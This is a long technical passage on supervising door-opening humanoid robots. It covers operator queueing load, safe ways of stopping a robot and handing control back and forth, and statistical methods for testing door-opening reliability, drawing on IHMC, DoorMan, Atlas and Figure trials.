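Suppose each robot goes through 12 doors an hour and needs help at 5% of them, and the operator spends three minutes helping each time. Ten robots then need help six times an hour, which takes 18 minutes, or 30% of the operator's time. Twenty robots need help 12 times an hour, which takes 60% of the operator's time.

Doubling the number of robots more than doubles the wait. If one operator answers calls in the order they arrive, the standard formula for the mean wait before help begins is

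W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the mean time the operator needs to help a robot, and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With ten robots, W is 3 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.3 minutes. With twenty, it is 3 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 4.5 minutes.

| Robots | Calls per hour | Operator busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 1.3 min | 9% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 4.5 min | 31% |
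| 30 | 18 | 90% | 27 min | 76% |

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and independently. But robots with the same software may fail together, for example when low sunlight causes glare on every glass door on one side of a building. If five call at once, the fifth waits 12 minutes on average.

It also assumes help times follow an exponential distribution, in which most calls are short and a few are very long. With a mean of three minutes, about 5% of calls take more than nine minutes. If every call took exactly three minutes, the mean wait would be half as long.

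The third assumption is that calls arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. This overstates the waits, because a stuck robot isn't passing any doors and so makes no new calls. A version of the formula for a fixed group of robots gives mean waits of 1.0, 3.2 and 8.3 minutes for the three rows of the table. Thirty robots are still too many for one person if a wait of several minutes matters.

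The 5% failure rate is optimistic compared with robots in published studies. DoorMan failed in 17% of its real-world trials. At that rate, ten robots would need slightly more than 60 minutes of help an hour, so the queue would keep growing while they worked.

Small changes in the help time matter too. The three minutes must cover working out where the robot is and what it has already tried. If this adds one minute per call, twenty robots keep the operator busy 80% of the time and the mean wait rises from 4.5 to 16 minutes. It is therefore worth having the robot send the last ten seconds of video and the name of the failed check with its call.

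The person who helps stuck robots also spends time on approvals. The push door in the earlier example needed three confirmations of about five seconds each. For ten robots, that comes to 30 minutes an hour, more than the 18 minutes spent helping stuck robots. For twenty, the confirmations alone fill the hour. Even with a single five-second permission per door, approving and helping twenty robots would take about 93% of the person's time.

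Approval by exception avoids that load, but it relies on the operator being free to object. With twenty robots, the operator is helping another robot 60% of the time, so roughly six in ten veto periods would begin with nobody watching. The software should at least stop the countdown while the operator is busy, but many steps would then have to wait for the operator, as they do when each step needs approval.

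### Waiting in a doorway

A robot that waits in front of a closed door mostly loses time, but one that waits in the doorway blocks everyone else, may hold a fire door open and has to keep its balance while the door closer pushes the door against it. Someone in a hurry may try to squeeze past or push the robot out of the way.

With twenty robots, each call for help lasts an average of 7.5 minutes, including the wait. At 12 calls an hour, an average of 1.5 robots are out of action at a time. If a third of the calls come from doorways, at least one doorway in the building is blocked about a third of the time.

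Answering doorway calls first cuts the mean wait in a doorway from 4.5 minutes to about 2.3, even if the operator always finishes the current call before starting another. The other robots then wait about 5.6 minutes on average. Raising the alert earlier is better still. Before it turns the handle, the robot can check its battery, its connection and the operator's availability, and stay outside if nobody could help within a minute or so. This won't prevent every blockage, because some failures only appear once the robot is in the doorway.

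More reliable robots would shorten the queue, but the operator would again get too little practice. If the share of doors that need help falls from 5% to 0.5%, ten robots call for help about five times in an eight-hour shift. A manager could give the same operator 100 robots, which would return the workload to 30%. But each robot would call about once every 17 working hours, so the operator would rarely know that robot's recent history or the door in front of it.

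Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that isn't practical. The operator of a door-opening robot could steer it through a practice door in a quiet area each morning and rehearse a few failures, including some in which no alarm sounds.

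## Stopping the robot and taking over

Pressing the stop button on a humanoid can itself cause an accident. Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safe, but a standing humanoid collapses because it stays upright only while its motors keep adjusting the pressure under its feet. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting separate safety rules for robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

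Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that a humanoid without power will fall and may hit things as it falls. The technology chief of the safety company FORT Robotics writes in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A falling 68-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up can release up to about 600 joules, about as much as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from three metres. According to MIT Technology Review, a study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE considers tipping over the main safety problem.

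### Four ways to stop

An emergency power-off (a Category 0 stop) cuts power to the motors immediately. It is the right choice for a robot that is thrashing on the floor or on fire.

A protective stop keeps the motors running and brings the robot to a safe state. Sun and colleagues define that state as standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised beside the body. Standing takes power, so the robot would still fall if its power were cut afterwards. In a Category 1 stop, the robot first comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. This is safe for a humanoid only if it ends the controlled stop in a posture it can hold without motors, such as sitting on the floor.

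A pause between sub-steps stops the robot only after it finishes the current one. In a March 2026 run that Calvert and colleagues timed, IHMC's humanoid Alex took six seconds to push a door open after unlatching it. If that movement is a single sub-step, a pause requested as it starts takes effect only once the door is open. This kind of pause is useful for checking the robot's work, but not for protecting someone behind the door.

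In a retreat, the robot undoes what it can by letting go of the handle, allowing the door to close and stepping back. This takes the longest but leaves the doorway clear.

Even a robot that stops quickly travels some distance first. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* recommends allowing up to about a metre for the company's four-legged RBQ to stop on a flat floor, and more on slopes. A robot with that stopping distance could come to rest in a doorway if it received the command half a metre away. A humanoid's stopping distance has to be measured on the actual robot, at the speed it uses near doors.

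### Stops that went wrong

Detailed public accounts of failed stops are scarce. One of the clearest is *Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. According to the company, the third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. The company moved the controller onto the robot and added a Category 1 stop, which also starts if the connection drops. The account gives no dates or number of falls and mentions no injuries.

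Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade-show audience in 2025 that the industry lacked even a basic red button for stopping a humanoid. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), which reported the talk, also mentions a video of a humanoid "having a meltdown". The article doesn't identify the robot or the cause, so it is unclear whether a stop failed.

### Whether the robot can stop without another step

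A walking humanoid cannot always stop where it is, because its capture point, the spot where it needs support to come to rest, lies ahead of its body. This point is v / √(g / z₀) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the robot's speed, z₀ is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. For a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres high, the capture point is about 0.15 metres ahead.

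If the front of the robot's foot reaches only 12 centimetres ahead, the capture point lies 3 centimetres beyond it and the robot has to take another step. The point keeps moving away while the other foot is in the air. If that step takes half a second, the stepping foot has to cover a spot about 28 centimetres ahead of where the centre of mass was at the start. In a doorway, the door panel, a raised threshold or someone's foot may be there.

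This robot can stop without stepping only if it is moving at less than 0.12 × 3.3 = 0.4 metres per second. At 0.3 metres per second, the capture point is nine centimetres ahead, which leaves a margin of three centimetres. A speed limit in the doorway therefore keeps an immediate stop possible, as well as softening any collision.

### What a late stop costs

Alex's six-second push also gives a rough estimate of how far a door moves before a remote operator can stop it. Suppose the panel is 0.8 metres wide and swings through 90 degrees at a steady speed. Its outer edge travels 0.8 × π/2 = 1.26 metres in six seconds, or about 0.21 metres per second. If the operator takes two seconds to notice someone and press the button, and the link adds half a second, the edge travels about another half metre before the robot begins to stop.

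Alex took 15 seconds to open a pull door. At that pace, the door's edge travels about 0.2 metres during a 2.5-second delay. To keep that distance under five centimetres, the robot would have to take more than a minute to open the door.

Software on the robot can react much sooner. Calvert and colleagues describe a check that counts the points a depth camera measures inside a virtual shape, such as a cylinder placed in the doorway. The check usually takes less than 10 milliseconds, and they have used it to detect people in the doorway. If the camera, the check and the motors together need 0.15 seconds, the door's edge moves about three centimetres in that time. A solid door can hide a person from the camera, so the robot also needs to react to unexpected resistance.

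The robot has to manage its balance and contact force by itself, and it must also respond without help when someone enters the door's path or its link to the operator fails. Slower problems can wait for the operator, provided the robot is standing securely and has stopped pushing.

### Software that stops the robot before it falls

WPI-CMU's Atlas had an automatic stop of this kind at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals. Its software continuously estimated the outside force on the robot and added the effect to the capture point. Atkeson and colleagues call the result the corrected capture point. For a horizontal force F on a robot of mass m, the correction is

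shift = F × z₀ / (m × g)

A 68-kilogram robot that pushes on a door with 45 newtons at about the height of its centre of mass has to lean six centimetres into the door to balance the push. If the hand lets go suddenly, the robot is still leaning, which uses up half of its 12-centimetre balance margin in front. A stop should therefore reduce the push gradually where possible.

While Atlas was using its arms, the software checked that the corrected capture point stayed within a safe region inside the outline of its feet. If the point left that region, the software cancelled the arm movements and froze the robot's pose but kept the balance controller running.

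A similar check stopped Atlas in the rehearsal when the cage around its head caught on a door frame. The walking software detected the sideways force, delayed lifting the next foot and stopped the robot with both feet on the ground so that the operators could free it. In the second Finals run, an electric forearm failed, wedged a drill into the wall and pushed Atlas backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operators moved it out of danger.

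Other warning signals did worse than the corrected capture point during the drill failure. The centre of mass position usually gave a warning too late because it leaves out speed. The centre of pressure under the feet produced too many false alarms, and during the recovery it indicated a second fall while the corrected capture point was moving back to safety.

Atlas attempted every task in both Finals missions without falling or needing anyone to touch it, and scored 14 of 16 points. Atkeson and colleagues credit the warning system with preventing two falls. On the first day, operators also noticed that one of the robot's feet had landed across two concrete blocks, stopped the robot and worked out how to recover.

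Two missions are a small sample, and the robot's slow pace made freezing much easier. Atlas took one 40-centimetre step every four seconds, an average of 0.1 metres per second, which puts the capture point only about three centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. The software also assumed that any outside force came from the robot's own actions, so these results do not show how it would respond to a person pushing the robot.

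Faster robots need a way to predict whether a stop would still work. Sun and colleagues train a neural network to do this. They take states from a robot's normal work, start the stopping movement from each one in simulation and record whether the robot reaches its safe posture without falling or making a forbidden collision. During operation, the network estimates the chance that a stop would succeed. If that chance drops below a set limit, the robot can begin to stop before anyone presses the button. The network applies to one stopping movement in a known task and setting, so for door opening, a team would have to include the door and its closer in the simulation.

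*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for when an upright stop looks impossible, which is to switch the motors to damping so that the joints resist movement as the robot goes down. The software attempts an upright stop only if two separate estimates have both indicated, over several recent readings, that it will work.

In simulation, a stopping policy brought a Unitree G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements. Of the upright stops the software approved, 99.78% succeeded, and it wrongly approved 3.89% of the starts that led to a fall. If these figures all describe the same starts, the software approved only about two thirds of the stops that would have succeeded and would have let the robot fall in the rest. That caution makes sense in an open hall, but an unnecessary fall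 is also a serious error when the robot is beside a person in a doorway.

The two estimates also leave out the arm joints, because leaving them out improved predictions for unfamiliar movements. A robot with its fingers hooked round a door handle can therefore get the same estimate as one with its hand free.

Long and colleagues cite another system that predicts falls more than 400 milliseconds ahead. An operator who takes 250 milliseconds to react and works over a link with a half-second delay cannot act on that warning in time, but software on the robot can.

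### Stopping in each phase of the door

The best way to stop the robot depends on what it is touching and where its feet are. The table gives a reasonable default for each phase, based on door mechanics and the evidence above.

| Phase | Stop | Hand | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Pause, or a protective stop with both feet on the floor | Stays off the handle | Stays shut, with the robot outside its swing |
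| Grasp and unlatch | Protective stop, then retreat | Eases the handle back until the latch engages, then lets go | Stays shut |
| Swing the panel | Immediate protective stop, then retreat | Stops pushing or pulling but keeps control of the panel | Stays still until the gap is clear, then closes slowly |
| Walk through | Finish the step, then leave on the clearer side | An arm keeps the panel off the robot | Stays open until the robot and any people are clear |

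If a robot stops while holding the lever turned, the latch stays retracted and a draught or a passer-by can move the door. The robot should let the handle return before it stops. If the door has already moved, the robot should follow the rule for the next phase instead.

"Freeze" also needs an exact definition. When the robot pushes a door, the target position for its hand is beyond the hand's actual position. If the software holds that target during a freeze, the robot keeps pushing at full force. To stop the push, the software has to move the target back to where the hand is, quickly if someone is touching the door and more gradually if balance is the only concern.

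Letting go of a half-open door is rarely safe, because the closer may shut it on someone's fingers. Holding the door still is a better first response, but if it is pressing someone against a wall, the robot has to move it back at once. On a pull door, the closer drags the panel away from the robot, along with any hand still gripping the handle.

An immediate stop may be the wrong response when the robot is in the doorway. Calvert and colleagues observed in 2026 that a robot going through a door may be unable to get out immediately and has to finish what it is doing before it aborts. It then needs abort movements that suit its posture and the stage of the task. This observation comes from long experience with such robots, not from a test of different ways to abort.

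Alex's runs suggest that the choice between backing out and continuing might change when the robot's shoulders reach the door frame. At the push door, Alex reached that point one second after it began to walk through and needed seven more seconds to get clear. At the pull door, it reached that point after nine seconds and needed five more. Before that point, the robot will often be able to back out. Afterwards, continuing is probably easier if the far side is clear. If someone is standing there, the robot needs a practised way to walk backwards while holding the door panel off its body. Covering each of the four phases, for push and pull doors with hinges on the left and right, requires writing and testing at least 16 abort movements.

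### Taking over the robot's hand

Suppose the robot has stopped with its hand on a stiff lever and the operator decides to take direct control. The robot first needs to be in a position it can hold, preferably with both feet on the floor and little force on the handle. The operator looks at a current image, the last failed check and the position of the door panel. If the robot is in the middle of a step, control should pass to the operator only after the foot is down. The robot's software should keep controlling its balance throughout.

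Next, the software has to stop sending its own commands to the arm. IHMC's system lets the robot and the operator edit the same footstep target, and the newest edit takes effect. This is convenient for adjusting a plan, but if a sub-step and an operator both control the same hand, their commands could alternate. A takeover needs a lock that lets only one of them control the hand at a time. With a learned policy, the lock has to be between the policy and the motors.

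The operator's pose then has to match the robot's. If the operator's hand is 20 centimetres from the corresponding position when control switches, the robot's target jumps by the same distance. At an arm stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, this calls for a force of 100 newtons, more than twice the 45-newton limit in the print-room example. The software can avoid the jump by copying only movement that happens after the switch:

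target = r₀ + (h − h₀)

Here r₀ is the position of the robot's hand at the switch, and h₀ and h are the positions of the operator's hand at that moment and now. At the switch, h equals h₀, so the robot's hand stays still.

This works less well for wrist angle. An operator whose wrist is already twisted 40 degrees at the start may be unable to turn the lever another 45. It is better to show the robot's hand as an outline in the headset and have the operator turn their own hand to match before the switch. The limits on force and speed should stay on. A good first test is a one-centimetre movement away from the lever, which shows whether the robot is following in the expected direction.

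### If the link drops

If the link drops during direct control, the robot still has the last command it received. If that command was a speed of 10 centimetres per second and the software keeps applying it for half a second, the hand moves another five centimetres. The robot should hold its position and ease off the handle if no message arrives within a set time. This limit has to be longer than the normal gaps between messages, or the robot will keep stopping on a poor connection.

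If the link to the operator does not return within a few seconds, the robot can retreat in a way that depends on the phase of the task. When the link returns, steering should not resume automatically, because the operator's hand will have moved. The operator has to match poses with the robot again first.

If the link fails while a robot is working by itself and has not yet unlatched the door, it should wait, because the operator's information about the corridor soon becomes too old to rely on. If the robot is already in the doorway, it should usually continue until it is clear of the doorway. With IHMC's software, an operator who reconnects can inspect the same run and continue it.

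### Giving control back

After turning the lever, the operator may want the robot to finish the task. The robot's stored information may now be wrong, because the operator has moved the robot's hand, the handle and perhaps the door. The software needs to measure all three again before it moves anything. IHMC's software can estimate from camera and depth images whether a door is closed, ajar or wide open.

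The operator then selects the sub-step to run next. In IHMC's behaviour tree, the operator does this by moving a marker that shows the next sub-step. To turn a door lever again, Calvert and colleagues go back to a hand position before the grasp rather than just repeating the turn, because the turning movement is calculated from the hand's starting position. If the hand started on a half-turned lever, the robot could try to turn the lever past its stop.

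The software should check the conditions for the chosen sub-step and show the first movement. After the operator confirms, the software releases the lock and takes control of the arm from its current position, without a jump in the target. The operator should keep watching until the first sub-step finishes.

A learned policy like DoorMan has no named sub-steps for an operator to select, and handing control back to it in the middle of a grasp would start it far from the starting position used in its trials. The more cautious choice is to let the door close, walk the robot back to that position and run the policy from the beginning.

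## Testing whether the robot opens doors reliably

How closely an operator needs to watch a robot depends on how often it fails, and a video of one successful run shows very little about that. IHMC produced better evidence in 2026 by repeating the task. On 2 January, its H1-2, a humanoid made by Unitree, stood in front of a pull door and opened it 32 times in a row. On 14 April, Alex walked up to and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. Calvert and colleagues report no failures in any of the three tests.

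Each test used a single laboratory door, with an operator at the screen throughout. The team did not repeat the walk through the doorway, because Alex's walking controller was not working well enough at the time. The team ran the H1-2 "just until we got bored" and stopped testing while the robots were still succeeding.

To support a claim about reliability, a team has to define success, before the first trial, along with the starting positions, the doors and conditions, the number of trials and the rule for stopping. During the trials it logs every intervention, retry, contact and fall, and afterwards it publishes every trial, including the failures.

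### Whether walking through counts

A robot's success rate for opening doors can be much higher than its rate for getting through them. Tang and colleagues measured both in simulation, with 256 trials for each method. An earlier method, UniDoorManip, opened the door in 190 trials but got the robot through in only 130. Their own policy opened the door in 252 trials and got the robot through in 249. Counting only opened doors would have put the two methods 24 percentage points apart instead of 46.

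IHMC's repeated trials in April 2026 ended once the door was open, before the robot walked through. In two timed runs that March, walking through took Alex 8 of 31 seconds at a push door and 14 of 45 seconds at a pull door. The April trials therefore left out between a quarter and a third of the task by time, and Nadia had fallen during that phase at its third door in 2024.

The definition also needs exact thresholds. Tang and colleagues counted a door as open only if the handle turned far enough to release the latch and the panel then passed 80 degrees, all within 20 seconds. A traversal counted only if the robot's base ended up at least a metre beyond the doorway. A trial failed if the base hit the door before the latch released. Xue and colleagues also placed DoorMan's finish line a metre past the frame. Neither definition requires the robot to close the door, so it could pass both tests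 and still fail the print-room command, which ends with the door latched.

Timing the robot also requires defining when the clock starts. Calvert and colleagues report 34 seconds for Alex's push door and 45 for the pull door, but the first figure includes three seconds before the robot began its approach, while the second starts with the approach. Measured from the start of the approach, the push door took 31 seconds. The difference is small here, but it could decide a comparison between two fast robots.

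### Starting positions, doors and people

The H1-2 ran its opening sequence in a loop from the same standing position. Its 32 successes show that it can repeat a movement, but not what happens if it stops five centimetres too far to the left. Alex had to walk up to the door each time, so its starting stance varied a little and each of its trials tested more than an H1-2 trial did.

A team can vary where the robot starts. Combining three distances from the door, three sideways offsets and three headings gives 27 starting positions, and the team can shuffle their order so that the hardest ones don't all come when the battery is low. It should also record any help the robot gets between trials, because an operator who nudges it into a better position before each run is doing part of the task being tested.

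The choice of test doors depends on the claim being tested. Showing that a robot reliably opens one particular door takes many trials at that door, while showing that it works throughout a building takes trials at many doors, ideally picked at random from a list. If the robot always fails at one door in 20, a random sample of ten doors has about a 60% chance of including none of the doors it can't open.

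A robot has to be tested on many doors to show how reliably it opens others, even if it is tested many times on each. Tang and colleagues' robot succeeded in 25, 31 and 29 of 35 trials on three doors that were new to it, or 81% overall. If all 105 trials are independent, that rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. But an estimate of the average success rate on other doors of this kind rests on only three observations, one per door, so its margin of error is about 22 points.

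Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses autonomous robots by their reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and constraints, and how well they transfer to new environments and objects. IHMC's repeated trials measure reliability at particular doors, but not how well the robot transfers to new ones.

The sample should also include different lighting, since a glossy door can look quite different at noon and at dusk, and people who get in the robot's way. On 13 March 2026, someone at IHMC held or pulled a door shut four times while Alex tried to open it. Alex opened it on the fifth attempt, but the person then stood in the doorway. Alex waited and began walking two seconds after the person moved away. It was through after 65 seconds without an operator stepping in. This single run shows that the robot can cope with such interference, but not how often it would. For repeated trials of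 this kind, a padded dummy is a better first obstacle than a person.

### How many successes are enough

Even a mediocre robot can have a good run. If a robot's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the lowest success rate that n straight successes leave plausible:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 11 successes, the formula gives 0.05^(1/11) = 0.76. A robot that fails almost one attempt in four would still complete Alex's push-door test without a failure about once in 20 tests. The table applies the same standard to other door tests, using the corresponding exact calculation where there were failures. The table's counts for ANYmal, the four-legged robot with an arm from Zhang and colleagues, come from Calvert.

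| Robot and door | What each trial covered | Result | True success rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, push door | Approach and opening | 11 of 11 | At least 76% |
| Alex, pull door | Approach and opening | 12 of 12 | At least 78% |
| H1-2, pull door | Opening only | 32 of 32 | At least 91% |
| ANYmal, pull side | Full traversal | 20 of 20 | At least 86% |
| ANYmal, push side | Full traversal | 18 of 20 | At least 72% |

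These limits apply only to the conditions in the tests. Alex's 76% limit is for one door, on one night, with one version of the software. Adding up IHMC's 55 successes would raise the limit to 95%, but the total would mix two robots, two doors and two different tasks. For estimating what share of a building's doors a robot can open, each of IHMC's tests is a single observation, however often the robot opened that door. With n = 1, the formula gives a lower limit of 5%.

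ANYmal's results are more useful to someone who needs a robot to go through the door, because its trials included walking through it. But ANYmal has four legs, so its results provide little evidence about whether a humanoid would keep its balance in the doorway.

Showing a success rate of at least 99% takes 299 successes in a row, and 99.9% takes 2,995. The H1-2 needed about nine seconds per opening, so 299 openings would have taken about 47 minutes and 2,995 just under eight hours. IHMC stopped after about five minutes. A longer run could also have exposed problems with warm motors, a draining battery or the robot's fingers, which Calvert and colleagues call somewhat delicate.

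Full traversals take longer. If each one takes 45 seconds, plus a minute to reset the robot and the door, 299 traversals would take nearly nine hours, and 2,995 would take about 87 hours.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of 299 straight successes. A robot needs a true rate of about 99.8% to have an even chance of passing. A team can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. One failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, also shows a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

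The team has to choose among these plans before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, has one failure, and only then extends the test to 473. A robot that opens the door exactly 99% of the time would have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets a second opportunity to pass.

Restarting the count after a failure is worse, because a robot that succeeds 80% of the time will manage ten successes in a row after about 42 attempts on average. A team that keeps trying can therefore nearly always film such a streak. Nothing in Calvert and colleagues' account suggests that IHMC did this. The team aimed for at least ten trials with Alex, lost count and kept going to avoid stopping short. Because there were no failures, losing count did little to weaken the result, but a fixed number of trials and an automatic counter would have removed the doubt.

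### Telling two success rates apart

DoorMan's 83% success rate is hard to use without the number of trials. Five successes in six attempts would round to 83%, but the true rate could then plausibly be as low as 42%. With 83 successes in 100 attempts, the lower limit would be about 76%.

Comparing DoorMan with the experts who steered the same robot, at 80%, takes far more data. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of trials needed in each group is

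n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For rates of 83% and 80%, the formula gives about 2,600 trials per group. With a minute for each reset, testing both groups would take more than 100 hours. Confirming the difference between DoorMan and newcomers, at 60%, takes fewer than 60 trials per group.

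In simulation, DoorMan's best version succeeded only six more times at push levers than at pull levers, out of 120 trials each. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that pull levers are harder for this policy.

A team can compare the robot with a human operator more efficiently by matching the trials. If the two take turns at the same door from the same starting position, an unusually stiff door closer affects both equally.

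### Sub-steps and second attempts

A robot can have a high success rate on each part of a task but a mediocre one on the whole. If a traversal has four sub-steps and the robot completes each one 98% of the time, it gets through the door 92% of the time (0.98⁴). To reach 99% overall, it needs about 99.75% at every sub-step. Nadia's program for a pull door had more than two dozen sub-steps. At 98% each, 24 sub-steps would give an overall success rate of only 62%.

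This calculation works only if developers measure each sub-step's success rate after the robot has actually completed the previous one. A grasp that works 98% of the time from a perfect stance may do worse from the stance the robot actually reaches. Testing sub-steps separately helps developers find the weak one, but they still have to test complete traversals.

Retries raise the success rate. If each attempt at a sub-step has an 80% chance of success, a robot that can try up to three times succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, provided the failures are independent, the robot notices them and they do no harm. Any of these conditions may not hold when a robot is opening a door.

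Suppose the robot always succeeds with three quarters of a building's door levers but only 20% of the time with the rest, which have an awkward shape. Its average success rate on the first attempt is still 80%, but allowing three attempts raises it to only 87%, because the robot keeps failing on the same levers. Alex's fifth attempt in March worked because the person whose hold on the door had caused the earlier failures had let go, but a lever's shape doesn't change between attempts.

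If the failures are independent but the robot fails to notice one in ten of them, its success rate with three attempts falls to 97%, and in about 2.4% of runs it carries on as though the sub-step had worked. The percentages are the same if the robot notices every failure, but one failure in ten makes it fall over. It then ends up on the floor in about 2.4% of runs, which is a much worse record than a reader would expect from the 97% success rate alone.

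### Logging what happened

Recording only success or failure leaves out most of this information. In June 2023, Nadia picked up a can of soup and put it down again in 1 minute 46 seconds. This would count as a success, although an operator supervised each step and had to retry the gripper by hand. Calvert and colleagues say much of the time went on tuning. Anyone deciding how many robots one person can supervise needs to know about the operator's help.

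The table shows one way to count events at a door.

| Event | Log entry | Unaided success? |
|---|---|---|
| The hand slips, but the robot grasps again and gets through | Retry, with its cause and duration | Yes, but not on the first attempt |
| The operator corrects the choice of handle | Intervention | No |
| The operator stops the robot for safety | Intervention, with the reason | No, even if the robot might have managed |
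| A shoulder brushes the frame | Contact, with its location and peak force | Yes, if the force stays within the limit |
| The door opens but the robot does not get through | Opening without traversal | No |
| The robot gets through, then falls before the finish line | Fall, with the phase | No |
| The robot reports that it has finished, but the door is still closed | Unnoticed failure | No |

By these rules, Alex's run with the obstructive colleague was an unaided success with four retries, because the colleague changed the conditions the robot faced but did not help it.

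The robot's software should write as much of the log as possible. Calvert and colleagues give the H1-2's total as 33 successes in one chapter of the dissertation and 32 in another. The difference hardly changes the lower limit, but it would have mattered if the disputed run had been a failure. A camera beside the door provides an independent check.

Publishing every trial lets others apply their own definition of success. IHMC lists its 23 Alex trials one by one, and Tang and colleagues give counts for each door. Readers can find the door where the robot did worst, which they couldn't do from an average.

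For the print-room door, a test plan that follows these rules might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Success | The robot is in the corridor, one metre past the frame, within 60 seconds. The door is latched. There was no fall, no intervention and no contact above the force limit. |
| Starting positions | 27 combinations of distance, offset and heading, in random order |
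| Conditions | Morning, afternoon and evening light, with the room lamps on and off |
| Number of trials | 473, passing with at most one failure |
| Stopping | After trial 473 or the second failure, whichever comes first |
| People | A separate set of trials with a padded dummy behind the door, in which success means stopping within the force limit |
| Changes | No software or hardware changes during the test. Any repair goes in the log. |
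| Publication | Every trial, with its video, log and software version |

Each traversal takes about 31 seconds and each reset takes a minute, so the main test would take 12 hours. If the robot passes, the result is a success rate of at least 99% at this door under these conditions. The result may not hold for the identical-looking door beside it, whose closer may be stiffer.

### What simulation and recordings can add

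A simulator can run thousands of door trials overnight, including ones that would break a real robot. It can also repeat a trial with only one thing changed, such as the stiffness of the door closer, to find the point at which the robot begins to fail. How far to trust the resulting percentages depends on how well earlier simulations matched reality. Tang and colleagues provide a useful check because they ran four methods on both 20 simulated doors and five real ones.

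| Method | Traversals in simulation | Traversals at real doors |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the commands of one simulated run | 14% | 18% |
| The same, shifted to match the detected handle | 53% | 37% |
| A standard imitation-learning policy | 65% | 66% |
| Tang and colleagues' policy | 97% | 97% |

The simulation ranked all four methods correctly, and its scores for three of them were within five points of the real results. It overestimated the fourth, which depends on detecting the handle's exact position, by 17 points. Tang and colleagues note that this method is sensitive to small errors in that position, so the simulated camera may have made the handle too easy to find.

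The choice of simulated doors also matters. Tang and colleagues tested their policy on the same range of variations it was trained on, so the 97% applies to familiar conditions. Xue and colleagues reserved some surface textures for testing, which better shows how DoorMan handles new ones.

Simulated successes should not count towards the 299, because a simulator includes only the problems that someone thought to model. More simulated trials would not have revealed the protruding part of the doorway that caught ANYmal.

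In log replay, developers feed camera images and sensor readings recorded during real runs to a new version of the software and compare its output with the old version's. This is an easy way to check whether an update still finds the handle in 10,000 old images, or whether a new alarm would have gone off before a past fall. The recorded images include real glare and fingerprints on the glass.

But a recording doesn't change in response to the new software. If the new software moves the hand two centimetres further to the right, the next stored image still shows the hand where the old software put it. From then on, the replay no longer shows what the new software would have encountered. The first row of the table suggests that a previous run is a poor guide to the next one. When the robot repeated commands that had worked once, without looking, it got through real doors in only 32 of 175 trials.

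Both methods are most useful after a software update. Strictly speaking, the old test results no longer apply then, since 473 trials with last month's version don't measure this month's, but repeating all of them after every small change is impractical. A team can first run the new version in simulation and on old recordings, check for anything that got worse, and then repeat a smaller set of real trials chosen in advance. The smaller set supports a weaker claim, since 60 straight successes show a success rate of at least 95%.

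### Figure's trials in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure, a Californian robot company, published results for its Helix 2.5 control model from the largest recent test of a humanoid in unfamiliar surroundings. The test did not measure door opening, but its rules are worth using in a test that does. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without new training. They tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. According to Market Business News, the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

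Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules for the trials. Figure fixed the scoring before they began and used one unchanged version of the model for each task in all 30 homes. It set aside the test objects beforehand and checked that none had appeared in the training data for the tasks. The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial failed if a person had to intervene for safety. The comparison between the two models was blind. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that each trial had its own starting arrangement and that Figure reset the scene in the same way for every model.

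*Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a commentary by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, and gives 8.3% rather than 9% for the comparison model. The gap is far too large to be chance with either figure. *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*, from Taiwan's NOWnews, breaks the results down into 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys, which is consistent with 140 trials of each task.

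The toy task shows how the risk of failure adds up over sub-steps. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys into a basket, and leaving one on the floor meant failure. With 14 toys, a 94% success rate on each would produce the 40% result if the attempts were independent. Under the same assumptions, a robot that opened each door 94% of the time would complete a route with 14 doors only about 40% of the time.

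All these numbers come from Figure itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that no independent reviewers have checked them. Adcock posted four hours of video, but that averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, too little time to tidy 13 toys, so the video probably shows only some of them. According to Market Business News, Figure does not claim to have solved general humanoid robotics.

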